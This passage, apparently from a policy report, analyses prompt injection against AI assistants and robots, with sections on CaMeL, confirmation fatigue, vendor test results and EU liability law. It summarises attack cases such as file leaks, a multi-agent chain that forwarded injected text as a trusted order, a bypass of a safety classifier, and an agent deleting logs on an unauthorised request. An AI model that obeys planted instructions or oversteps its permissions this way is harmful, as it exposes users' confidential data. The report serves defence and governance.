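- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail without approval only to the user's own inbox, and those messages could leak files when the user opened them.
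- Anthropic had limited which web pages its Claude chatbot could open. A researcher still extracted a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then tightened the limit.

These cases show that a manufacturer can easily overlook a channel through which data can leave, so a regulator should test any claim that an agent cannot communicate externally. They do not refute the Rule of Two, since data can only leave if some channel is open.

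### Separating instructions from data at system level

Blocking all mail to new recipients is crude. A finer restriction takes account of where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with ordinary software built around the language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

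1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs the address, a "quarantined" model reads the email and returns one. This model cannot use any tools.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an email. Before it sends anything, it checks a security policy, for example that mail may go only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

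Willison's earlier design had the two models but did not record where each piece of data came from. An attacker could not add a step to the program, but could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the reminder would then go to the attacker.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a guarantee with two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the actions, in the sequences, that the program allows, and that the program depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The second part is that the interpreter enforces the security policy on every tool call, so the protection it gives depends on how well that policy is written. The guarantee holds even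 if an email completely fools the quarantined model, so the proof by Pant and colleagues does not apply to it.

Published figures differ on how much useful work is lost with CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs about as well as an undefended agent on AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes 67 percent of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in a rerun with the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

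*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two related policies that also restrict where data may flow. Both reduced attack success to below 1 percent. The agent completed 62.5 percent of ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2 percent under the other, compared with 83.7 percent when it had only the benchmark's built-in defense. Because results can differ this much between policies, a manufacturer that reports one figure should state which policy produced it.

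The loss of performance is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each action and the privileged model is not allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan in advance that covered everything it might encounter. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models.

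Some requests do not fit the design at all. If the user tells the office assistant to do whatever the emails in the inbox ask, the required actions are in the untrusted text, and the privileged model cannot plan them without reading it. CaMeL also leaves several kinds of attack uncovered:

- An email can still corrupt a summary of that email. Tallam and Miller note that the summary may even repeat the attacker's instruction, which the user then carries out.
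- An attacker can steer the agent within the approved plan. Foerster and colleagues did this with a fake cookie notice that sent the agent to the attacker's website.
- Policies check one action at a time. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they cannot easily express rules about a whole sequence of actions.
- The design trusts the user's request, so a user whom someone has tricked into pasting a malicious request has no protection.
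- Secrets can leak indirectly, for instance through how long a program runs or how often it repeats a step.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarized the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The summary carried an attacker's text, and the second agent included it in its instruction to the third. The third agent therefore treated the text as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers had switched off all security policies, and a policy restricting recipients might have stopped the email. On their wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. None succeeded when the agents exchanged instructions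 and data through separate channels.

CaMeL would let the office assistant send a reminder to an address the user typed, but would stop it from sending a client's file to an address found in a stranger's email. It would not guarantee that the assistant's inbox summaries are accurate. A manufacturer could reasonably use CaMeL to control sending and deleting while warning users not to rely on summaries for deadlines.

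### Limits on a robot that hold whatever the model commands

The warehouse robot's manufacturer can limit force, speed and distance with a separate controller that overrides the model. This controller must take its readings from its own sensors, and the model must not be able to change the controller's settings. Otherwise an attacker who controls the model can raise the limits.

A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, which is ½*mv*² for a robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v*. A loaded robot weighing 600 kilograms has 675 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 meters per second but 75 joules at 0.5 meters per second. A force limit stops the motors when the robot pushes too hard against something.

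A separation limit is meant to prevent contact altogether, by stopping the robot whenever a person comes closer than

*d* = *v*ₕ(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, *t* the time the controller takes to react, and *a* the braking rate. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stands still, and the other two are how far the robot travels. If the person walks at 1.6 meters per second, the controller reacts in 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes at 1.5 meters per second squared, *d* is about 3 meters for a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second and about 1 meter at 0.5. A real system needs an extra margin for sensor errors.

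These limits work equally well against a malicious recording, a misheard order and a software bug, and engineers can test them without knowing anything about prompt injection. But they don't cover every harm, and the Blindfold trial showed that a robotic arm can carry out harmful instructions even with its speed limited. A slow robot can also block a fire exit or stack pallets so badly that they fall an hour later. Stopping has its own dangers, since an attacker who can trigger the separation limit at will can halt the whole warehouse. The manufacturer therefore needs further limits for particular harms, such as areas the robot may not enter and a maximum stacking height.

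### Asking a person to confirm

Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two rely on a person to approve risky actions, and the best available evidence suggests that people approve them too easily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

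The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee with a client's files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue, and a manufacturer should not rely on a confirmation button for protection if users see it dozens of times a day.

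Asking users for permission less often, and only for decisions that matter, may work better. Anthropic's users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, although many of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety. The office assistant could ask only when a message goes to a new recipient or contains a confidential file. Ordinary software should display the actual address and attachment, because an attacker who controls the model could also influence the model's description of them.

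### What makers report about the remaining risk

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands that the testers saw. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. The agents used a browser through a simple test connection, without the safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions.

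| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no additional safeguards (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Zero successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. More importantly, the attacks were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the test did not include attackers who adapted to the model being tested. The result is also weak evidence of how OpenAI's models would compare under attacks designed for each company's product.

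Nineteen days after Anthropic's post, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got past auto mode on Opus 5. Willison (2026) mentions a claimed success rate of 80 percent. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the numbers behind such claims. The main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. As Rehberger notes, these samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they show that the rate against a skilled attacker was not zero. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

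OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its browser agent. In a December 2025 post, it acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and described a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, but it did not give attack success rates from before or after the update. Customers therefore cannot tell how much the update helped.

OpenAI has also restricted what the agent does. It asks for confirmation before purchases and emails, and Fortune (2025) reported a logged-out mode, which keeps the agent out of the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users attentive on sensitive sites. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT, though injected text can still affect the answers. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone, because it makes the product less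 useful. Willison infers that the default settings do not reliably protect users against a determined attacker. That seems right, and it matters for regulation because a manufacturer that already offers a safer setting cannot claim that nothing more was possible. It can claim only that it judged the loss of usefulness too great for most users.

### Monitoring, staged release and switching off

David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool can be an early sign of one. He suggests logging enough to recognize suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and produces. For an office assistant, such logs would contain confidential mail, and the manufacturer would have to protect them as carefully as the mailbox. Monitoring also needs to trigger a response. Auto mode, for instance, returns to manual approval after three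 blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Such a response may prevent another leak, but it cannot recover a file that has already leaked.

Releasing a product in stages limits how many people a newly discovered attack can harm. Anthropic first offered Claude Cowork as a "research preview" to subscribers on its most expensive plans. Willison reported PromptArmor's file leak on 14 January 2026, and by 16 January the preview was also open to subscribers paying $20 a month. A staged release offers little protection if the results of one stage do not affect when the next begins. Before the first release, the manufacturer should decide which results would delay the next stage, such as an adaptive attack that extracts a confidential file.

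A manufacturer can use its own servers to switch off the assistant's ability to send mail, if it built sending as a separate function. The robot is harder to switch off safely, because some robots may be offline when the order is sent, and one that loses power while holding a pallet in the air is still dangerous. Robots therefore need a safe state, with the load lowered and the brakes on, that staff on site can trigger. A remote switch also needs strong protection, because anyone who takes control of it can stop every robot the manufacturer has sold.

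### Disclosing a flaw that has no patch

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often keep the details private until the manufacturer has a patch. When no patch is coming, this practice leaves users exposed indefinitely without their knowing it. Users who are warned can do a good deal to protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a confidential mailbox or turning on a mode like Lockdown Mode. The warning must be specific enough to act on, such as "an email from a stranger can cause this assistant to send your files to others" rather than "AI can make mistakes."

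Attackers learn almost nothing from a general warning about prompt injection, because the technique is already public, but a tested attack on a particular product saves them the work of finding one. The manufacturer can usually publish the affected functions, the possible harm and the protective settings immediately, and withhold the working attack until it has blocked that particular attack. Statutes may set deadlines for reporting to the authorities, and American law may require a warning after sale, but neither justifies delaying the warning to customers.

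Google publicly lists data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its programming tool, and says it is working on fixes. According to Willison, researchers who report such attacks therefore receive no reward. Users benefit from the admission, but the reward rule may discourage researchers from finding out how bad the problem is. A manufacturer could instead pay for reports that demonstrate a new kind of harm, even if the underlying flaw is known.

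Security advisories can record that a fix is missing. The Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard machine-readable format, distinguishes "none_available" from "no_fix_planned" and has separate entries for workarounds and mitigations. A customer might wait if a fix is not yet available, but should change settings or suppliers if none is planned.

Vulnerability databases fit attack classes less well. A record in CVE, the most widely used catalogue, normally identifies one flaw in particular products and versions, so customers can check whether their version is affected and install a newer one. Prompt injection affects practically every product that gives untrusted text to a language model, and no version is free of the flaw. Its severity depends on what the deployer has connected to the model, and a model running on the manufacturer's servers may change without a new version number.

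A record can also make a product look safer than it is. After researchers extracted customer data from Salesforce's AI agent in 2025, the company corrected its list of trusted addresses and restricted the links the agent could produce. A database could fairly mark that leak as fixed, though the agent's model might still follow instructions hidden in a customer's message. CWE, a companion catalogue, describes general types of weakness, so it suits an attack class better, but it does not show buyers how exposed a given product is. Manufacturers could fill the gap with a permanent advisory for each product, listing the harmful actions an attacker might still trigger, the result and date of the last adaptive test, and the recommended settings.

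### Deciding whether to sell

The manufacturer then has to weigh the remaining harm against the product's benefit for each use. A low attack success rate can justify selling an assistant that drafts replies, because a person can correct a bad draft. The same rate may be unacceptable for an assistant that can send a law firm's files to any address, since one successful attack could be irreversible and the attacker can keep trying. The manufacturer could sell the drafting assistant now and withhold automatic sending to new recipients until it has an architecture such as CaMeL with tested policies.

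The manufacturer could sell the robot, with the separate controller installed, to warehouses that keep people out of the robot's area. It should not sell the same robot for a shop floor, where strangers can both speak to it and stand next to it, until the robot has a defense that survives adaptive attackers. Some customers will find the restricted products too limited and buy from a less careful competitor. Losing those sales gives the careful manufacturer a good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, but it does not make the unrestricted product safer.

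## What should an organization that uses the system do?

An organization that deploys an office assistant largely determines how much harm a successful prompt injection can do, because it connects the mailboxes, grants the permissions and appoints the people who supervise the system. It also knows whose mail the assistant will read, which the manufacturer seldom does because it sells the same product to hospitals and marketing firms. The deployer can also decide not to use the product.

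### Access, actions and supervision

Organizations often grant an agent more access than its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored by agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, illustrates this with an imaginary company. To make purchasing run smoothly, the company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions were carried out through a trusted agent. Good permission controls from the manufacturer would not have helped, since the company itself chose the permissions and did not review them again.

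The deployer also decides who may give the agent orders. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to clean up the firewall logs as well. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The company could have prevented this by not giving the agent permission to delete logs.

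### What national cyber agencies advise

In his NCSC post on prompt injection, David C warned buyers about anything sold as able to "stop" the attack. He also wanted the people responsible for the risk in an organization to know that some of it will remain.

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the six agencies go further and say that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide in advance which actions need human approval. The agencies expect organizations to prioritize containing risk over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

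Taken literally, this advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks rules out an agent that reads patients' mail. But a deployer could argue that the agencies tolerate riskier uses with stronger controls, because the same document notes that agents already support mission-critical work in defense and infrastructure and recommends human approval for "high stakes actions". The guidance is not legal advice and is not binding, but a deployer that ignored it would have to explain why.

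Later advice has been similar. In August 2026, after an incident it linked to agents taking unintended shortcuts, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals, too, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The UK's NCSC issued interim advice the same month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency told firms to work out how much autonomy a system needs and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, it recommended a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only what the task requires. DIGIT reports that the agency also wants named people to be responsible for agents in these riskier uses.

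Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, sounds more welcoming in its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), where it says it is "fully supportive" of safe and secure AI across the public sector. That statement covers AI in general, so it does not contradict the narrower warning about agents.

### Deciding whether to use the assistant

A deployer can turn this advice into a procedure:

1. Describe the task and check whether something simpler would do, such as a web form or an ordinary mail rule.
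2. List everyone who can get text in front of the model. Assume that one of them controls it, and write down what that person could read, change or send.
3. For each outcome, ask who would suffer and whether anyone could undo the harm.
4. Remove data and actions until the organization could justify the worst remaining risk to the people who would bear it.
5. Name the people who approve risky actions, read the logs and can switch the system off.
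6. If the remaining functions are not worth having, do not use the system. Otherwise start with a small trial and decide beforehand what would end it.

In step 4, the deployer should estimate the likelihood of a successful attack over the whole period of use. The best model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had an attack success rate of 0.5 percent. Even at that rate, an attacker who sent one email a week would have about a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a year, if the attempts were independent. The deployer needs to test its own configuration before relying on a lower figure.

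Suppose a hospital wants the assistant to handle the mailbox that receives referrals from family doctors and questions from patients. Anyone can write to that address. An attacker who controlled the model could send out patients' records, and the hospital could not get them back. The hospital could prevent this by having staff approve every outgoing message, provided it also closed less obvious channels such as links and calendar invitations.

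Approval would not stop the assistant from leaving an urgent referral out of its summary or marking it as read. Somebody would have to go through the inbox to catch this, so the assistant would save little time. The hospital should therefore keep the assistant away from this inbox. A web form with fixed fields could route referrals to the right department without a language model. The assistant could still summarize supplier newsletters for the purchasing department, as long as it had no access to patient data or payments.

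A marketing firm wants to use the same assistant for its general enquiries, and keeps client files where the assistant cannot open them. A successful attack could expose other people's enquiries, or hide an enquiry, which may lose the firm a sale. It could also produce a misleading draft, but an employee can correct that before sending it. The firm can reasonably accept these risks and use the assistant for summaries and drafts.

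Automatic replies need more care even here, because an attacker could ask the assistant to include text from other emails in its reply. Ordinary software could send a fixed acknowledgement instead. The firm should also reconsider its use of the assistant if its work changes. For example, if it is preparing to announce a client's merger, a leak could move the client's share price, so the assistant should not have access to that client's email.

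### Proving that security was adequate

Both organizations' mail contains personal data, so in the EU both must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and the nature and purposes of the processing. The duty applies to the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and to any processor that handles it on the controller's behalf. The hospital would normally be the controller, while a manufacturer that runs the assistant on its own servers would often be a processor.

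The leading case on this duty after a cyberattack is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. Attackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and personal data appeared on the internet, in a breach that affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared somebody would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was at fault. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

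The Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks and does not claim to eliminate them. However, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. A national court must first identify the risks of the processing and assess their likelihood and severity, then examine whether the measures suited those risks. It must consider how the controller applied the measures and their practical effect, and it may not rely on an expert's report alone to find them adequate.

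A controller also does not escape liability just because criminals carried out the attack. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, for instance by showing that any failing of its own did not contribute. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), a press release, adds that fear of misuse can count as damage.

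If a hospital's assistant leaked patient records, the hospital could cite the research showing that nobody can fully stop prompt injection, and the court could not treat the leak alone as proof of poor security. The patient would reply that the hospital could have kept the assistant out of the mailbox. She could quote the Court of Justice's statement that measures must aim to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". The hospital would have to rely on cost and purpose, the other factors in Article 32, and show that the assistant's benefit justified the risk. A few minutes saved each day would be a weak justification. The marketing firm would have a better case because it had kept client files away from the assistant. Its written answers to the six steps above would help prove it.

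### High-risk systems and critical services

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act imposes further duties on deployers, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. An assistant that summarizes general office mail probably isn't high-risk, but it could be if the hospital used it to help decide which patients to see first. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

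The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the manufacturer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately.

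It is unclear how the duty to suspend applies to a flaw that everybody knows about. The more plausible reading is that a deployer must suspend use when it learns something that changes its assessment of the risk, such as a published attack that works on its product, or a log entry showing that the assistant opened a file nobody had asked for. On a broader reading, the published research on prompt injection gives every deployer reason to see a risk from the first day, so nobody could use a language model in a high-risk system that reads outsiders' text. Legislators would be unlikely to put such a broad ban in a paragraph about monitoring. Since the wording does not settle this, a deployer should record in advance what would make it suspend use.

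NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security, covers "essential" and "important" organizations in critical infrastructure and public administration. A large hospital is likely to be covered, but a small marketing firm is not. According to *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity*, by Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, the board must approve and oversee the organization's cybersecurity measures and is personally liable for failures. The organization also needs a policy for handling vulnerabilities. It has 24 hours to notify regulators of an incident that significantly affects its services, compared with 72 hours for a personal data breach under the GDPR. A hospital's board should therefore not let the IT department decide whether to accept a flaw that has no patch.

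### Duties to employees

Employers also have to protect the staff who work with the system, a duty that matters most for the warehouse robot. In February 2026, the New South Wales Parliament passed the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, which defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The wording is not limited to accidents, so an employer whose robot obeys strangers' voices would probably have to plan for a malicious order as it would for a brake failure.

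Section 21A separately covers systems that allocate work. The employer must consider whether the allocation leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. An attacker could cause excessive workloads by planting instructions in a message that a scheduling agent reads. The law firm Holding Redlich explains that the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work, so an employer could not simply blame the manufacturer. Holders of a workplace entry permit, typically union officials, may also require the business to help them inspect a system when they suspect a violation.

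Law firms differ on when the new duties begin. Holding Redlich expects the core duties to start on a date set by proclamation, without waiting for the regulator's guidelines. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* puts the start of most changes at least one month after those guidelines appear. Employers gain little by waiting, because the law extends a general duty of care they already owe.

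Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026) shows that the amended Act still lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favorable to workers.

### What a contract can shift

A contract can set how the manufacturer and the deployer divide a loss. In a disclaimer, the manufacturer refuses responsibility for certain losses, such as those that follow when the assistant reads an outsider's text. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for claims against it. The manufacturer may cap the amount, or promise to pay only if the deployer kept the recommended settings. An audit right lets the deployer inspect the manufacturer's test results or run its own tests.

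None of these terms binds a patient whose records have leaked. If 10,000 patients each won €500 from the hospital, it would owe €5 million. An indemnity capped at one year's fees of €60,000 would leave the hospital to pay the remaining €4.94 million itself or through an insurer. The hospital should compare the cap with its worst outcome before signing, because a cap that looks generous next to the software's price may cover very little of the harm.

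Audit rights can be worth more than a small indemnity, because after C-340/21 the deployer has to prove that its security was appropriate, and the manufacturer holds much of the evidence. The hospital should ask for the results of the latest test with adaptive attackers, prompt notice of new attacks and model changes, and the right to leave without penalty if the manufacturer weakens a safeguard. A small marketing firm may be unable to negotiate such terms, but it can choose a supplier that publishes its test results, or limit what it connects to the system.

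### Why a deployer can hardly plead surprise

A deployer facing a claim can no longer credibly argue that it could not have foreseen prompt injection as a class of attack. Cyber agencies and the companies that sell the products have published warnings about it. Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling agents, states in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". McNeil has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the independent tests support him.

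In *Prompt Injection*, the lawyer Millendorf (2026) advises users as well as developers to test models in their own context and prepare for incidents. He thinks it is unclear whether negligence, product liability or some future law would apply to a failure to test. Simon and colleagues expect claimants in California to cite a company's failure to adapt to AI-enabled attacks as direct evidence that its security was unreasonable. Their claim concerns attackers who use AI, but a claimant could make the same argument about attacks on a company's own AI.

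Signing a disclaimer can make the deployer's position worse. If the contract names prompt injection as a risk the deployer accepts, its signature shows that it knew of the risk. Knowledge alone does not make the deployer liable, since it may have taken every appropriate measure, but because it knew, a court will ask what it did about the risk.

A deployer can still be surprised by a particular attack route. Before researchers showed that Copilot Cowork could leak files through messages to the user's own inbox, a firm that had applied all of Microsoft's recommended restrictions could plausibly say it had not foreseen such a leak. After the researchers published their findings, a firm that kept using the function without closing the route could no longer say so.

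## Do safety laws demand a defense that does not exist?

A deployer can limit the harm from prompt injection, but the manufacturer decides what goes on the market. Two EU laws restrict that decision. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates most software and connected hardware. Neither clearly requires a complete defense against prompt injection. On their most plausible reading, both require a manufacturer without one to reduce the risk by other means until the remaining risk is acceptable, even if that means limiting the product or not releasing it. One phrase in the CRA seems to demand more, and a strict reader could treat it as a ban on products without a complete defense.

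### The systems covered by the AI Act

Articles 8, 9 and 15 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. An assistant that summarizes office mail is probably not one. The model that David C's recruiter uses to score CVs is a better test case, because employment is one of the fields in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The manufacturer of a CV screener still has time to prepare. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under EU safety legislation. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the requirements generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A manufacturer that rebuilds an exempt screener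 around a new model in 2028 could therefore make it subject to the requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 8* requires high-risk systems to comply with the rest of the requirements, "taking into account" their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A manufacturer therefore does not have to use a technique that exists only in one laboratory's preprint. But it cannot excuse a weak product by pointing to equally weak competitors if specialists generally accept that something better is available. CaMeL, the design that separates instructions from data, may still be too new to be "generally acknowledged", but restricting what a model can do after it reads a stranger's text is not too new, since national cyber agencies already recommend it.

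### Can a manufacturer ignore a risk that nobody can remove?

Article 9 requires the manufacturer to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. But paragraph 3 limits this duty to risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. A manufacturer might argue that Article 9 does not cover prompt injection because nobody can eliminate it.

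That argument confuses the flaw, which is that the model may obey text in a CV, with the risk, which is that a dishonest candidate gets the interview instead of an honest one. The manufacturer can reduce this risk without repairing the model, for instance by having ordinary software extract qualifications into fixed fields or a recruiter read every CV before anyone is rejected. Paragraph 3 also covers risks that can be "mitigated", and even a useful warning to recruiters counts, so few risks from prompt injection would fall outside it.

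The word "reasonably" gives the manufacturer a better argument. If the safest option is to stop the screener from ranking candidates, the manufacturer can argue that this is an unreasonable way to mitigate the risk because most customers will no longer want the product. Paragraph 5 weakens that argument because it requires the manufacturer to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development, and removing a function is nearly always feasible. This wording is softer than the Commission's original proposal, which required reduction "as far as possible". The change helps a manufacturer that cannot build a reliable filter, but it helps less if the manufacturer could have left out a dangerous function.

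The manufacturer could reply that Article 8 takes the intended purpose into account, and that a screener that cannot rank candidates no longer serves its purpose. This reply has some force, since the Act regulates high-risk systems rather than abolishing them. But the manufacturer chooses the intended purpose. If it could lower the required level of safety by choosing a more ambitious purpose, the duty would be weakest for the most dangerous products.

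Paragraph 5 also requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable". A manufacturer that has done everything technically feasible must therefore still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer cannot sell the system for that use.

Paragraph 3 may leave a gap, because it limits "the risks referred to in this Article", and paragraph 5 is part of the same article. On a literal reading, a risk that nobody could reduce at all would also be left out of the overall residual risk, so nobody would have to judge it. A court would probably reject a result so contrary to the article's purpose, but no court has had to decide because the requirements do not yet apply.

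For most Annex III systems, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance before sale, so the company that wants to sell the system is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Paragraph 8 offers some protection against wishful thinking by requiring the manufacturer to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. For example, if it decided that a planted instruction may change the shortlist in at most one of 1,000 attempts by adaptive attackers, it could not declare a rate of one in 50 acceptable after seeing the results. The reference to probabilities also suggests that the legislature did not expect every attack to fail.

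Article 9 treats some attack classes differently. Prompt injection happens while the screener is doing its intended job of reading strangers' CVs, whereas a jailbreak is misuse by the user. The duty to adopt measures in paragraph 2(d) mentions only risks from intended use, but paragraph 5 refers to all risks the manufacturer has identified and evaluated, including those from foreseeable misuse. The better reading is that jailbreaks also call for measures.

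### What "resilient" means in Article 15

Article 9(3) limits only Article 9, so a risk it leaves out may still come under Article 15. Article 15 also protects more than health, safety and fundamental rights. If a planted instruction made the screener reveal an employer's confidential salary plans, Article 15 would apply even if Article 9 did not.

Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems "shall be resilient" when an unauthorized outsider exploits a weakness to change their use, output or performance. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV closely fits this description. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. The sentence on attacks sounds absolute, and because it omits "as possible", a lawyer could argue that it imposes a stricter duty.

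The rest of Article 15 makes that reading unlikely. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and the sentence after the absolute-sounding one requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Paragraph 5 also lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, and measures for responding would be unnecessary if every attack were expected to fail. In engineering, a resilient system keeps working or recovers when something goes wrong. Article 15 is therefore best understood as a demanding duty of effort.

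The list names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not name prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples broadly as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which fits a CV with a hidden instruction. A manufacturer should therefore not assume that prompt injection falls outside the list.

Manufacturers will want to know how much resilience is enough. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard would help most if it required tests with adaptive attackers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU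 AI Act* (2025) notes that evidence from verifying AI systems is still fragmented across organizations, disciplines and uses, so authorities may find it hard to compare different manufacturers' results.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable flaws

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", which include the warehouse robot. Whether it applies to the office assistant depends on how the manufacturer supplies it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of Commission guidance, explains that software users access only remotely is usually outside the Act. An assistant that employees open in a browser and that runs entirely on the manufacturer's servers may therefore not be covered. If employees install an app, the CRA covers the app. It also covers the remote processing the app needs, if the manufacturer developed that processing or had it developed.

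Many assistants send their text to another company's language model. The recitals, or introductory explanations, of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) exclude cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A manufacturer could argue that the vulnerable part of its product is such a service. It would still have to secure the app, which controls whether the model's answer can trigger an email.

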